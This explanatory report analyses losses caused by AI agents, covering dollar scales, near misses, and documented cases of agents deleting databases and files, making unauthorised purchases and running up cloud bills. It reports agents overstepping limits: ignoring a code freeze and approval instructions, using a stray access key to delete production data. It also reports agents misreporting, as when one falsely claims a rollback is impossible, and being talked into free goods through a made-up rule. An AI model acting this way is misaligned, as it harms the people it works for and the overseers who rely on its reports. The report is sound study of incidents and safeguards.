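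Damage to trust is even harder to measure. OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives reputational and psychological harm as examples of harm that is hard to quantify. If an agent falsely reports that it has undone a change, the hours spent finding out can be given a monetary value, but the developer's later reluctance to believe the agent has no obvious one. A company's share price is an unreliable measure of lost trust because it reflects much else. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI went viral, technology shares lost around $1 trillion, which would be level 12, although no system had malfunctioned. New York's law excludes losses in share value from its $1 billion test, as does Manifold's question.

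A fixed dollar threshold doesn't account for who bears the loss. Losing $2 million could close a ten-person company but would barely affect a large bank. The OECD's definition of a disaster handles this better because it compares the damage with a community's capacity to cope. However, it is vaguer, so two careful people could easily disagree about whether a town had coped. Dollar thresholds suit the scoring of forecasts, which requires a yes-or-no answer, but they will miss some events that ruin the people involved.

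### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. The two deletions of temporary tables in production are examples.

A near miss counts as zero on the money scale, because the forecasts are about damage that happens, and the cost of what might have happened depends too much on who estimates it. The next table in the database could have held old logs or every customer's payment history. But near misses count in full in estimates of the chance of a destructive mistake. If ten agents delete tables in production and nine of those tables turn out to be worthless, all ten agents made a mistake, and counting only the one loss would understate the number of mistakes tenfold. Near misses also show what agents have permission to destroy, but people have little reason to report them.

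California and New York require developers to report one kind of critical safety incident even if it harmed nobody. It occurs when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. An accidental deletion that caused no harm would not qualify.

Deleting a database is usually more than a near miss even when somebody restores it from a backup, because the outage and the repair still cost money. It helps to record two losses, one before recovery and one after. For example, if an agent deletes data worth $5 million and the company recovers all of it for $50,000, the loss is at level 6.7 before recovery and 4.7 after, so the backup reduced the loss by two levels. The lower figure is the one to compare with a forecast, and the higher one is a better guide to what the same mistake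 would cost a company without backups.

### Can many small losses make a disaster?

About 417,000 losses of $2,400 would add up to $1 billion. If each of the 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed had cost that much, the total would be $1.3 million, nearly three orders of magnitude less. Their collection includes only failures that users chose to report, so the true total is surely larger. If agents ran 100 million sessions a year, one $2,400 loss in every 240 sessions would add up to $1 billion a year.

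Whether many small losses together count as a disaster depends on the purpose of the count. For a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, a thousand losses of $1 million matter about as much as one loss of $1 billion. Perset and Aranda's definitions allow for this view by covering a "series of events", and they note that small incidents could accumulate into a serious one. California, New York and Manifold all require a single incident. There is a good reason for that too. A thousand separate companies can each repair their own damage over a year, but a sudden loss of the same total size in one place may overwhelm the people responding to it. The forecasters were also asked about one event, so adding up a year of cloud bills would change the question after they had answered it.

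It is difficult to decide whether losses with a shared cause count as one event. Suppose a faulty update makes 10,000 agents each destroy $100,000 worth of data on the same afternoon. The total is $1 billion, and most people would call it one event, as they do the CrowdStrike outage. If the same fault caused the same losses over two years, while its maker knew and did nothing, it is less obvious that they would be one event. A reasonable rule is to add losses together when they come from the same fault and happen before anyone has had a fair chance to correct it. Neither state's law defines a single incident, so a regulator or a court would have to decide.

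## Deleted databases, cloud systems and files

Four losses on live systems are documented well enough to trace from the agent's task to the recovery. In July 2025 an agent emptied a database belonging to the business community SaaStr. That December, part of Amazon's cloud service went down after engineers let the company's own agent make changes. Deletions followed at the course provider DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and at the software company PocketOS in April. Most of what outsiders know comes from the systems' owners, and some early news stories misstated how much they had lost.

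### SaaStr's contacts database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he was building a web app for it on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language descriptions (*vibe coding*). The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article that describes the app as a front end for a database of business contacts. After nine days Lemkin declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything.

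The agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr's own account. At some point its database queries came back empty. It then ran `npm run db:push`, according to screenshots described in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. In many projects this command changes the structure of a database to match the code, and it can delete data that no longer fits. The records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies disappeared.

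The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, and the result may only be a plausible story. The command in the screenshots is better evidence, though it doesn't show why the agent treated an empty result as something it had to fix.

The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one. Replit also used a single database for development and live data, though Lemkin had assumed there were two. The agent therefore needed no extra key to reach the live records. In Wang and colleagues' offline version, agents wiped the rows by running tests instead, which they could do for the same reason.

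When Lemkin asked about undoing the deletion, the agent wrongly told him it was impossible. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* reports that he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and recovered the records. Fortune also credits Lemkin with the recovery, while Fast Company credits Replit. Both could be fair, since Lemkin started the rollback and Replit had kept the copy. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback would reverse database changes. Lemkin nearly missed this option because he believed the agent.

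The lasting loss was small. According to heise online, the data was real but the product was a demo app, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. That estimate may be too high, because SaaStr says he had put more than 100 hours into the app before the deletion, and the rollback presumably saved much of that work. At $100 an hour, 100 lost hours would be worth $10,000, or level 4 on the logarithmic scale. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund, NDTV reported.

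### DataTalks.Club's course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses on data engineering and related subjects. He published the most detailed of the four accounts, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He describes the incident hour by hour and blames himself for the deletion.

The deletion involved Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems based on a written description. Terraform lists everything it has created in a *state file*. The command `terraform plan` compares this file with the description and shows what would change, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the file. If the file is missing, Terraform treats the cloud as empty. If someone replaces it with a different state file, `terraform destroy` deletes what the new file lists.

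On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was moving another project's website to the cloud service Amazon Web Services (AWS). Claude Code advised him to keep the site separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had forgotten that the state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of existing systems. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

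The agent began removing the duplicates through AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder to the new machine and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. When it couldn't finish the job with the command-line tool, it proposed `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler". This would have been a sensible way to remove the duplicates with the newer state file, but the old one described the live platform. Grigorev thought the proposal logical and let the agent run the command. At about 11 pm it deleted the network, the servers and the database, along with the database's automatic backups.

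The small setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) gives as the root cause, is only half of the explanation. A missing state file makes Terraform create duplicates of resources that already exist. Terraform deletes only what its state file lists, so deleting the live system also required the old file. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) calls that file stale, and it did leave out the evening's duplicates. But it still listed the live platform accurately, which is why the command removed nearly everything.

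The agent's permissions covered every part of the platform. Terraform ran in a mode that skips its usual request for approval, and Grigorev turned on AWS's protection against deletion only afterwards. He reviewed the proposal before the command ran, but he relied on a mistaken belief about what the state file contained.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. One table had 1,943,200 rows. AWS had made its nightly backup at 2 am, but Grigorev could no longer open it. Around midnight he paid for faster support, which raised his AWS bill by about 10%. Support staff confirmed that the deletion request had covered the database and all of its backups. They then found a copy that he couldn't see, and an AWS team restored it. The platform came back about a day after the deletion.

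While he waited, Grigorev planned for the possibility that the data was gone for good. He thought he could find a way to continue the course then running, but the data for older courses would have been lost permanently. He hadn't known that AWS held the extra copy, so he couldn't have relied on it when he decided how much to let the agent do.

### PocketOS's rental bookings

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion of the PocketOS database to Friday, 24 April 2026. The company's founder described the incident the next day in a long post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

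Crane was using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging copy when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that a stored password or key wasn't the one the system required. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, or virtual disk. It looked for an access key, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, and it is almost certainly the one that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes.

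The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. This explanation has the same weakness as the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked, but it fits what happened better.

Crane had created the key to add and remove web addresses, but it could also delete volumes, and he says nothing warned him of this. He claims that every Railway key had the same unlimited power. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that keys limited to one workspace or one project were available and that Crane's was the broadest kind. But Abdelwahab concedes that the choice wasn't obvious to someone making a key, and that the easiest route produced a key with more access than the work needed. Crane also wanted keys limited by type of action. He may well be right about this, since the narrower keys Abdelwahab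 describes are limited by where they work, and it isn't clear that any of them could have changed a web address without also being able to delete a volume.

Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but no such delay applied when a program sent the request directly. PocketOS also lost access to its backups, and the newest copy it could use was three months old. Crane says Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with it, and he quotes the company's documentation to that effect. Abdelwahab says instead that the deletion made them look unavailable.

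On Saturday morning, customers arrived to pick up cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing months of data.

Several news stories reported lasting data loss. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months, and Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, called the gap between the old backup and the deletion a permanent loss. Both turned out to be wrong, because Railway recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Kaya and colleagues attribute the recovery to the provider's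 own backups. Crane announced the recovery in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, mentions the recovery in its entry, but the machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage.

The 30-hour figure is also misleading. It covers the time from the deletion to Crane's post, and by then his customers were already working again with old data. The recent bookings were missing for about two days. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. If so, the repair was quick, and most of the delay came before the right people at Railway were working on it. Crane says he had alerted the chief executive publicly within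 ten minutes of the deletion.

The emergency work was actual harm even though the data was recovered, and small rental firms that had no say in how PocketOS used its agent had to do much of it. Crane gives no dollar figure for the work.

### The interruption at Amazon

AWS runs systems for a large part of the internet, so an agent with wide access there could do far more damage than at the other three owners, which are small organisations. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that part of AWS had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to Reuters' summary of the article, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to carry out some changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One of them said the engineers had let the agent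 resolve an issue without intervention, but it remains unclear what the issue was.

Engineers regularly delete and rebuild test environments to clear faults, where the wait is not a problem. Doing the same to a live system leaves customers without the service until the new copy is ready.

In a published reply, Amazon confirmed an interruption but said it had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. It said that computing, storage and databases kept running and that no customer contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. The Decoder adds that the region was one of two in mainland China and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

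The 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources. Amazon called the event brief and never gave a duration, but it didn't dispute the figure in its reply. It did reject as "entirely false" the claim that a second event affected AWS. Amazon had told reporters only that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". The two statements are compatible if the second incident happened in an internal system.

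The dispute over blame is partly about which mistake caused the incident. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which reposts text from the Financial Times article, has the most detail on permissions. Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same access. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would have. So Amazon is right that people made errors first. But broad permissions only make a deletion possible. If the newspaper's account is correct, the agent chose to carry it out, and Amazon's reply does not deny this. On that account the case is a mishap, despite the earlier human carelessness.

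Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the same problem is a better argument. An engineer with the same access might have made the same mistake, and the company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Outsiders can't check that without error rates for work done with and without AI tools.

In the December interruption, AWS customers in one region temporarily lost a tool for viewing their bills. Nobody has reported lost data, and Amazon's engineers presumably restored the service. The reposted article compares the interruption with a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which had a different cause and took many companies' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT. The October outage shows that AWS can fail on a scale that matters for a $1 billion threshold.

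### A comparison command that emptied a database

In July 2026, a command that looked harmless caused a smaller loss. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's post on Reddit. The developer had connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database and let it run commands on its own. The task was to rework the site's comparison pages.

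The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, in Prisma, a tool for managing that structure. For the comparison, Prisma can use a *shadow database*, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied it and began rebuilding the structure from an outdated set of files. The reset hit all 22 tables and removed nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated files didn't include them.

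The agent told the developer about the mistake within minutes. The developer recovered part of the content from backups and data held elsewhere, but had to rebuild the site and fill in the rest. The recovery was less complete than at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club or PocketOS, although much less was at stake. The only source for this account is one person's post.

A confirmation prompt might not have helped here, because a person approving commands one by one could easily have let this one through. The words "migrate diff" do not suggest a deletion, and the dangerous part was an address further along the same line. On the day Antipov's article appeared, Prisma published *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), which says that coding agents "keep wiping production databases" and announces a version with no shadow database. Prisma had a reason to stress the old version's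 faults while promoting the new one, so this is better evidence that such deletions recur than of how often they do.

No deletion larger than the known cases seems to have become public by the end of October 2026. Kaya and colleagues, who were still adding analyses then, chose SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS as their examples. They would probably have mentioned a much bigger case, but this is only weak evidence, and it doesn't cover November and December.

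### Files, mailboxes and a computer that wouldn't start

On a personal computer, an agent often has the owner's full rights, and there may be no hosting company with a spare copy.

One of the earliest known cases happened to Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In autumn 2024 he asked a home-made agent built on Anthropic's Claude to find his desktop computer on the local network and connect to it. The agent did so, then went on to upgrade the system software and edit the settings that control how the computer starts, after which the computer would no longer start. Shlegeris said he had noticed what the agent was doing and let it continue because he was amused.

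In July 2025 a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, to move some files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed and the agent went on as if it had worked. Windows can rename a file instead of moving it when the destination folder doesn't exist, so each file got the same name and overwrote the one before it. The agent could have caught this by listing the folder's contents after the first move.

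A user of Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, reported a bigger loss in late 2025. The user had asked the agent to clear a project's cache, but it ran the delete command on the top level of the drive instead of the project's folder. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and recovery software failed to restore many of the deleted files.

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails in bulk from the mailbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and can manage email. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, which worked on a small test mailbox. Her real mailbox was so large that the program had to condense the conversation, and in doing so lost her instruction. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

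Some reports are harder to check. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer later deleted the post. The speed is plausible, since one command can delete a whole folder, but the number of files is a poor guide to the loss. A modern software project can contain tens of thousands of files that a tool downloaded automatically and could download again, and a few hundred lines written by hand may be worth more than all of them. Crane also mentions a Cursor user who asked for help finding duplicate articles, after which the agent deleted a dissertation and the operating system, but he gives no details.

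Stories like these attract a lot of attention online, which gives people some reason to exaggerate. Shlegeris's and Yue's accounts deserve more trust than anonymous posts because both described their own embarrassing mistakes under their own names. Even if every story is true, each loss affected one person. The most serious losses are probably those of personal files that had no backup, and measuring harm in dollars would hardly capture them.

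### Table of cases

Few of the owners published any dollar figure, so the table describes the losses in words. The entries for reach are estimates.

| Date | Case | Reach | Loss | Recovery | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Shlegeris's home-made agent | One desktop computer | Computer would not start | Unclear | Fairly good: owner's account under his own name |
| July 2025 | SaaStr, Replit's agent | The app and its only database | Records of 1,206 executives and over 1,190 companies; up to 100 hours of work | Records restored by Lemkin, using Replit's rollback | Good: owner's account and screenshots; Replit confirmed the deletion |
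| July 2025 | Gupta, Gemini CLI | Files on one computer | Most files in one folder | None known | Fair: owner's reconstruction |
| Late 2025 | Antigravity user | At least one drive | Contents of the drive | Little or none | Fair: one user's report |
| December 2025 | AWS, Kiro | The engineer's access, extent unknown | One service in one region, for a reported 13 hours | Service restored, presumably by Amazon | Mixed: four unnamed people, and a reply from Amazon that disputes the cause |
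| February 2026 | Yue, OpenClaw | A whole mailbox | Emails deleted in bulk | Unclear | Fairly good: owner's account under her own name |
| February 2026 | DataTalks.Club, Claude Code | The whole course platform and its backups | About a day offline; 10% higher AWS bill | Full, from a copy held by AWS | Very good: detailed account by alexeyondata, who takes the blame |
| April 2026 | PocketOS, Cursor | Everything in a Railway account | About two days without recent bookings; emergency work by rental firms | Full, by Railway | Very good: accounts by both Crane and Abdelwahab, who agree on the recovery |
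| July 2026 | Personal website, Claude Opus 5 | The whole live database | 22 tables | Partial, from backups and other sources | Weak: Antipov relies on one Reddit post |
| September 2026 | Developer's project, Claude Code | Files on one computer | Reportedly 48,218 files | Unclear | Very weak: a Reddit post, since deleted |

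## Unauthorised purchases and unexpected bills

An agent can cost its user money by buying something the user hasn't approved, setting up a service far more expensive than the job needs, or giving away money or goods. These losses are easier to measure than deleted data because there is usually a bill or a receipt.

### Buying without approval

In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an early computer-use agent from OpenAI, by asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. The agent needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and Fowler didn't think about the credit cards he had saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and he said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, the agent switched to another service, Instacart. Fowler wrote in his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted,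 that a few minutes later he got an alert that he had just made a purchase there.

The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, the amount given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. The agent reported $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees. Fowler mentions no refund.

When OpenAI launched Operator, it said the agent "should ask for approval" before submitting an order, Futurism noted. After Fowler's purchase, the company said Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This wording suggests that confirmation requests were left to the model, and that no separate software blocked an order until the user approved it. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous cases. ChatGPT's later agent mode also asks before making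 a purchase, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers, AARP reports.

Fowler lost little because eggs are cheap. As far as he could tell, only the limit on his card would have stopped a larger order.

An agent committed Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, to a much larger sum. He had told the agent, made by the company Tasklet, to find him a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* (2026). CBS doesn't report whether he paid any of it, so the $30,000 isn't a verified loss. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, said such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. He also advised people not to shop with agents yet, even though he sells them.

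Agents with permission to buy can still buy the wrong things. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run real businesses, put an agent named Mona in charge of a Stockholm café in 2026, with a project budget of about $21,000 (Fresh Cup, *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe*). Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café. Petersson of Andon Labs thought the agent had probably forgotten its earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model can read at one time (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *The barista is human*, 2026). Mona also bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026). Another Andon Labs agent, which runs a shop in San Francisco, ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). The surplus goods probably cost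 hundreds of dollars, not thousands, and the café can still use the napkins.

### Choosing costly services

The $2,400 cloud bill that Al Hasan and Biswas grade as critical began when a developer asked Claude Code to set up systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a development dataset. It didn't check the amount of data, the price levels or which services the developer already had. It set up a database meant for large companies at $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning about the cost. The whole environment should have cost about $30. No spending limit stopped the charges, and Al Hasan and Biswas mention no refund.

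In May 2026 another agent ran up a larger bill in a day. Its operator wanted to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run for practice, to find out which services its machines offered. The operator gave the agent a deadline and full access to an AWS account. Most machines on DN42 are small, but the agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other equipment. It then ran its setup template repeatedly, which created duplicates of everything. The operator noticed when their card was charged $6,531.30 by AWS, which later agreed to accept $1,894 instead, according to InfoQ (2026).

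Part of that bill may not have been the agent's fault. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* describes how members of the network misled the agent and deliberately wasted its outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for. The extra traffic was closer to an attack than to a mishap like the oversized servers, and it's unclear how much each added to the bill.

The Azure database cost about $12.50 a day and the DN42 scan about $6,500, roughly 500 times as much. An alert that arrived a day late would therefore have done little to limit the DN42 bill.

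### Giving money away

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the results. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat. The two companies told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler, so people handled every order the agent placed.

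The steepest drop in the shop's value came after the agent bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. It also gave discount codes to employees who pressed for them and gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The experimenters bore the loss, and Anthropic doesn't state the total in dollars.

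A second phase used newer models and showed the agent what each item had cost. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay, so that a person would check every purchase. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). A second agent, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits.

The two agents also nearly agreed to a futures contract on 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, promising to pay the customer the difference if the price rose. The onions were worth $260 at that price, but the shop would have owed $540 if the price had reached $2 a pound. An employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the chief executive agent cancelled it.

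The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tested Claudius for three weeks in late 2025. The agent started with $1,000. Futurism reports that people approved its orders at first, and that it could later spend up to $80 on its own. Joanna Stern, whose article To Vima republished, describes how a colleague got the agent to set all prices to zero by citing a made-up company rule. The agent also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper recovered part of the money by returning the PlayStation. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably approved that order.

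It is debatable whether this was a mishap. The reporters were trying to make the agent fail, and one of them later forged board documents to get free goods again. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it sells.

An agent made a larger transfer by accident, if its owner's account is right. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana and told it to make itself a millionaire. Strangers created a joke currency named after the agent and sent it 5% of the supply. Two days after the launch, a user on X asked for 4 units of Solana to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent tried to send about $300 worth of the joke currency but sent its entire holding, some 53 million tokens, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

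Pash said he had restarted the agent after its session crashed. Its notes on disk survived, but the conversation that contained its wallet balance didn't. The agent bought a few tokens to give away, saw 52 million in the wallet, assumed they were all from the new purchase and sent them. According to a repost on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the cause was instead a misplaced decimal point. Pash's explanation is probably the better one, because it is more detailed and he could inspect the agent's files.

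The value of the loss is less certain than the number of tokens. SolanaFloor puts it at $441,000, while the agent's post, quoted by ForkLog, gave a figure of a quarter of a million dollars. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and reportedly got around $40,000, because there weren't enough buyers at the quoted price. Pash couldn't have sold that many tokens quickly at the full price either, so $40,000 is a better estimate of what he lost. He had paid nothing for the original tokens. Publicity then raised trading fees, and by the end of the weekend the wallet reportedly held more than $300,000. Some traders suspected the incident was a stunt.

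### Card limits, refunds and chargebacks

A confirmation step can stop an unwanted purchase before payment. British payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale, which Downes, in *I'm a consumer rights expert*, cites as a main reason fully autonomous shopping agents aren't readily available in the UK. If the confirmation fails, the card's credit limit still caps the loss. That limit may be thousands of dollars, so Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (2026) relays advice to give an agent a separate account with a small balance.

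After a purchase, the user can try to return the goods. Target changed its terms in March 2026 so that anything a customer's authorised Gemini agent buys counts as authorised by the customer. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that Target's ordinary returns policy still applies. Returns work well for items such as an unwanted lamp, but less well for fresh food or services already used.

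A *chargeback* lets the bank that issued a card take a payment back from the seller after a dispute. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. But a purchase is hard to call unauthorised when the user logged the agent in and told it to shop, even if it bought the wrong thing. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks consider the user responsible for such purchases. In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by the errors of specified agents. Kiplinger names American Express as the only credit card provider with such protection.

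Better records don't settle who should pay. Google's payment protocol for agents can show what information each party received, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that this doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve.

Cloud accounts lack several of these protections. The provider supplies the service first and charges for it later, so an order may go through without anyone confirming a payment. A card limit can block the charge, but the customer still owes the money. A chargeback is unlikely to succeed because the provider did deliver what the account ordered. The customer then has to rely on the provider's goodwill, as in the DN42 case, where the provider reduced the bill by 71%.

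Warnings can also come too late. According to Wiggers in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, practitioners say that cloud billing lags an agent's spending by about a day. He also describes a three-person agency that got a $14,000 bill in one day after attackers took its access keys. The bill came from an attack rather than an agent's mishap, but an agent with the same keys could have spent money just as fast.

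Once the network confirms a cryptocurrency transfer, nobody, including a bank, can reverse it, and the wallet's owner can only ask the recipient to send the money back. A single mistake can empty the wallet, but the loss can't exceed the balance. Pash's agent had this limit, whereas a cloud customer can end up owing more than they have.

### The largest and smallest losses

| Case | What the agent could do | Limit | Loss | Money returned |
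|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's eggs, 2025 | Order with a saved card | Card limit; confirmation failed | $31.43 | None reported |
| Azure database, Al Hasan and Biswas | Create paid cloud services | None that took effect | $2,400 | None reported |
| Project Vend, first phase, 2025 | Choose stock, set prices, give discounts | People handled orders | No total published | No |
| Wall Street Journal, 2025 | Choose stock, set prices, order goods | $1,000 to start; later $80 per order without approval | Over $1,000 | Partly, through the returned PlayStation |
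| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Trade and send cryptocurrency | Wallet balance | About $40,000 at the sale price; $441,000 on paper | No, though later fees refilled the wallet |
| DN42 scan, May 2026 | Use a whole AWS account | None that took effect | $6,531.30 | AWS cut the bill by $4,637.30 |
| Stockholm café, 2026 | Order from wholesalers | Project budget of about $21,000 | Surplus stock, no total published | None reported |

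The eggs are the smallest loss with a known amount, at level 1.5 on the logarithmic scale. The largest is the Lobstar Wilde transfer, at $40,000 (level 4.6), nearly 1,300 times the price of the eggs. Anyone can check the transfer on the public blockchain, but the only evidence that it was a mistake is Pash's account. If that account is wrong, the largest loss is the DN42 bill, at about 208 times the price of the eggs, although AWS reduced that bill to less than the Azure bill. Even at its paper value of $441,000, the Lobstar Wilde transfer was less than one two-thousandth of a $1 billion disaster.

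## What collections of incident reports can and cannot show

The best-known mishaps became public because an owner wrote about them or a journalist found out, so they may be unusual. In 2026 four groups of researchers published larger collections, three of reported failures and one of logged sessions. These are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make but much weaker evidence of how often agents cause damage, and they contain very little about what the damage cost.

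### Three collections of reports and one of sessions

Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry covers events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needs a source page that they could open and a word-for-word quotation from it. The quotation proves that somebody made the claim, but not that every detail is right. Wang and colleagues go further and treat a report as a claim about causes that an experiment can test. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

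Al Hasan and Biswas gathered 16,586 GitHub *issues* (public posts where people report problems with a tool) from 13 projects, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which ones might describe a safety failure, which left 789. Human reviewers removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational impact, and confirmed 547.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports about agents' misuse of file access, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came mostly from social media, product forums and blogs. They could confirm harm in 158 cases. Another 49 were demonstrated attacks, and 83 were only weaknesses. Their damage figures cover the 207 cases in the first two groups. They also built a file system meant to prevent such damage, so they had some reason to stress the danger.

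The fourth collection doesn't depend on anyone reporting a failure. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions whose logs developers had made public. A language model searched the logs for *misalignments*, meaning here breakdowns that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected. It found 29,896, then rejected some for lack of evidence in a second pass, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

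| Collection | One entry is | Entries | Serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | A publicly disclosed event or weakness | 487 | Real harm in 81 of the 336 in which a generative agent acted (24%) |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | A failure that a user reported on GitHub | 547 | 326 rated high or critical (60%); data loss in 170 |
| Zhong and colleagues | A public report of file misuse | 290 | 40% not fully recoverable, among those with a known outcome |
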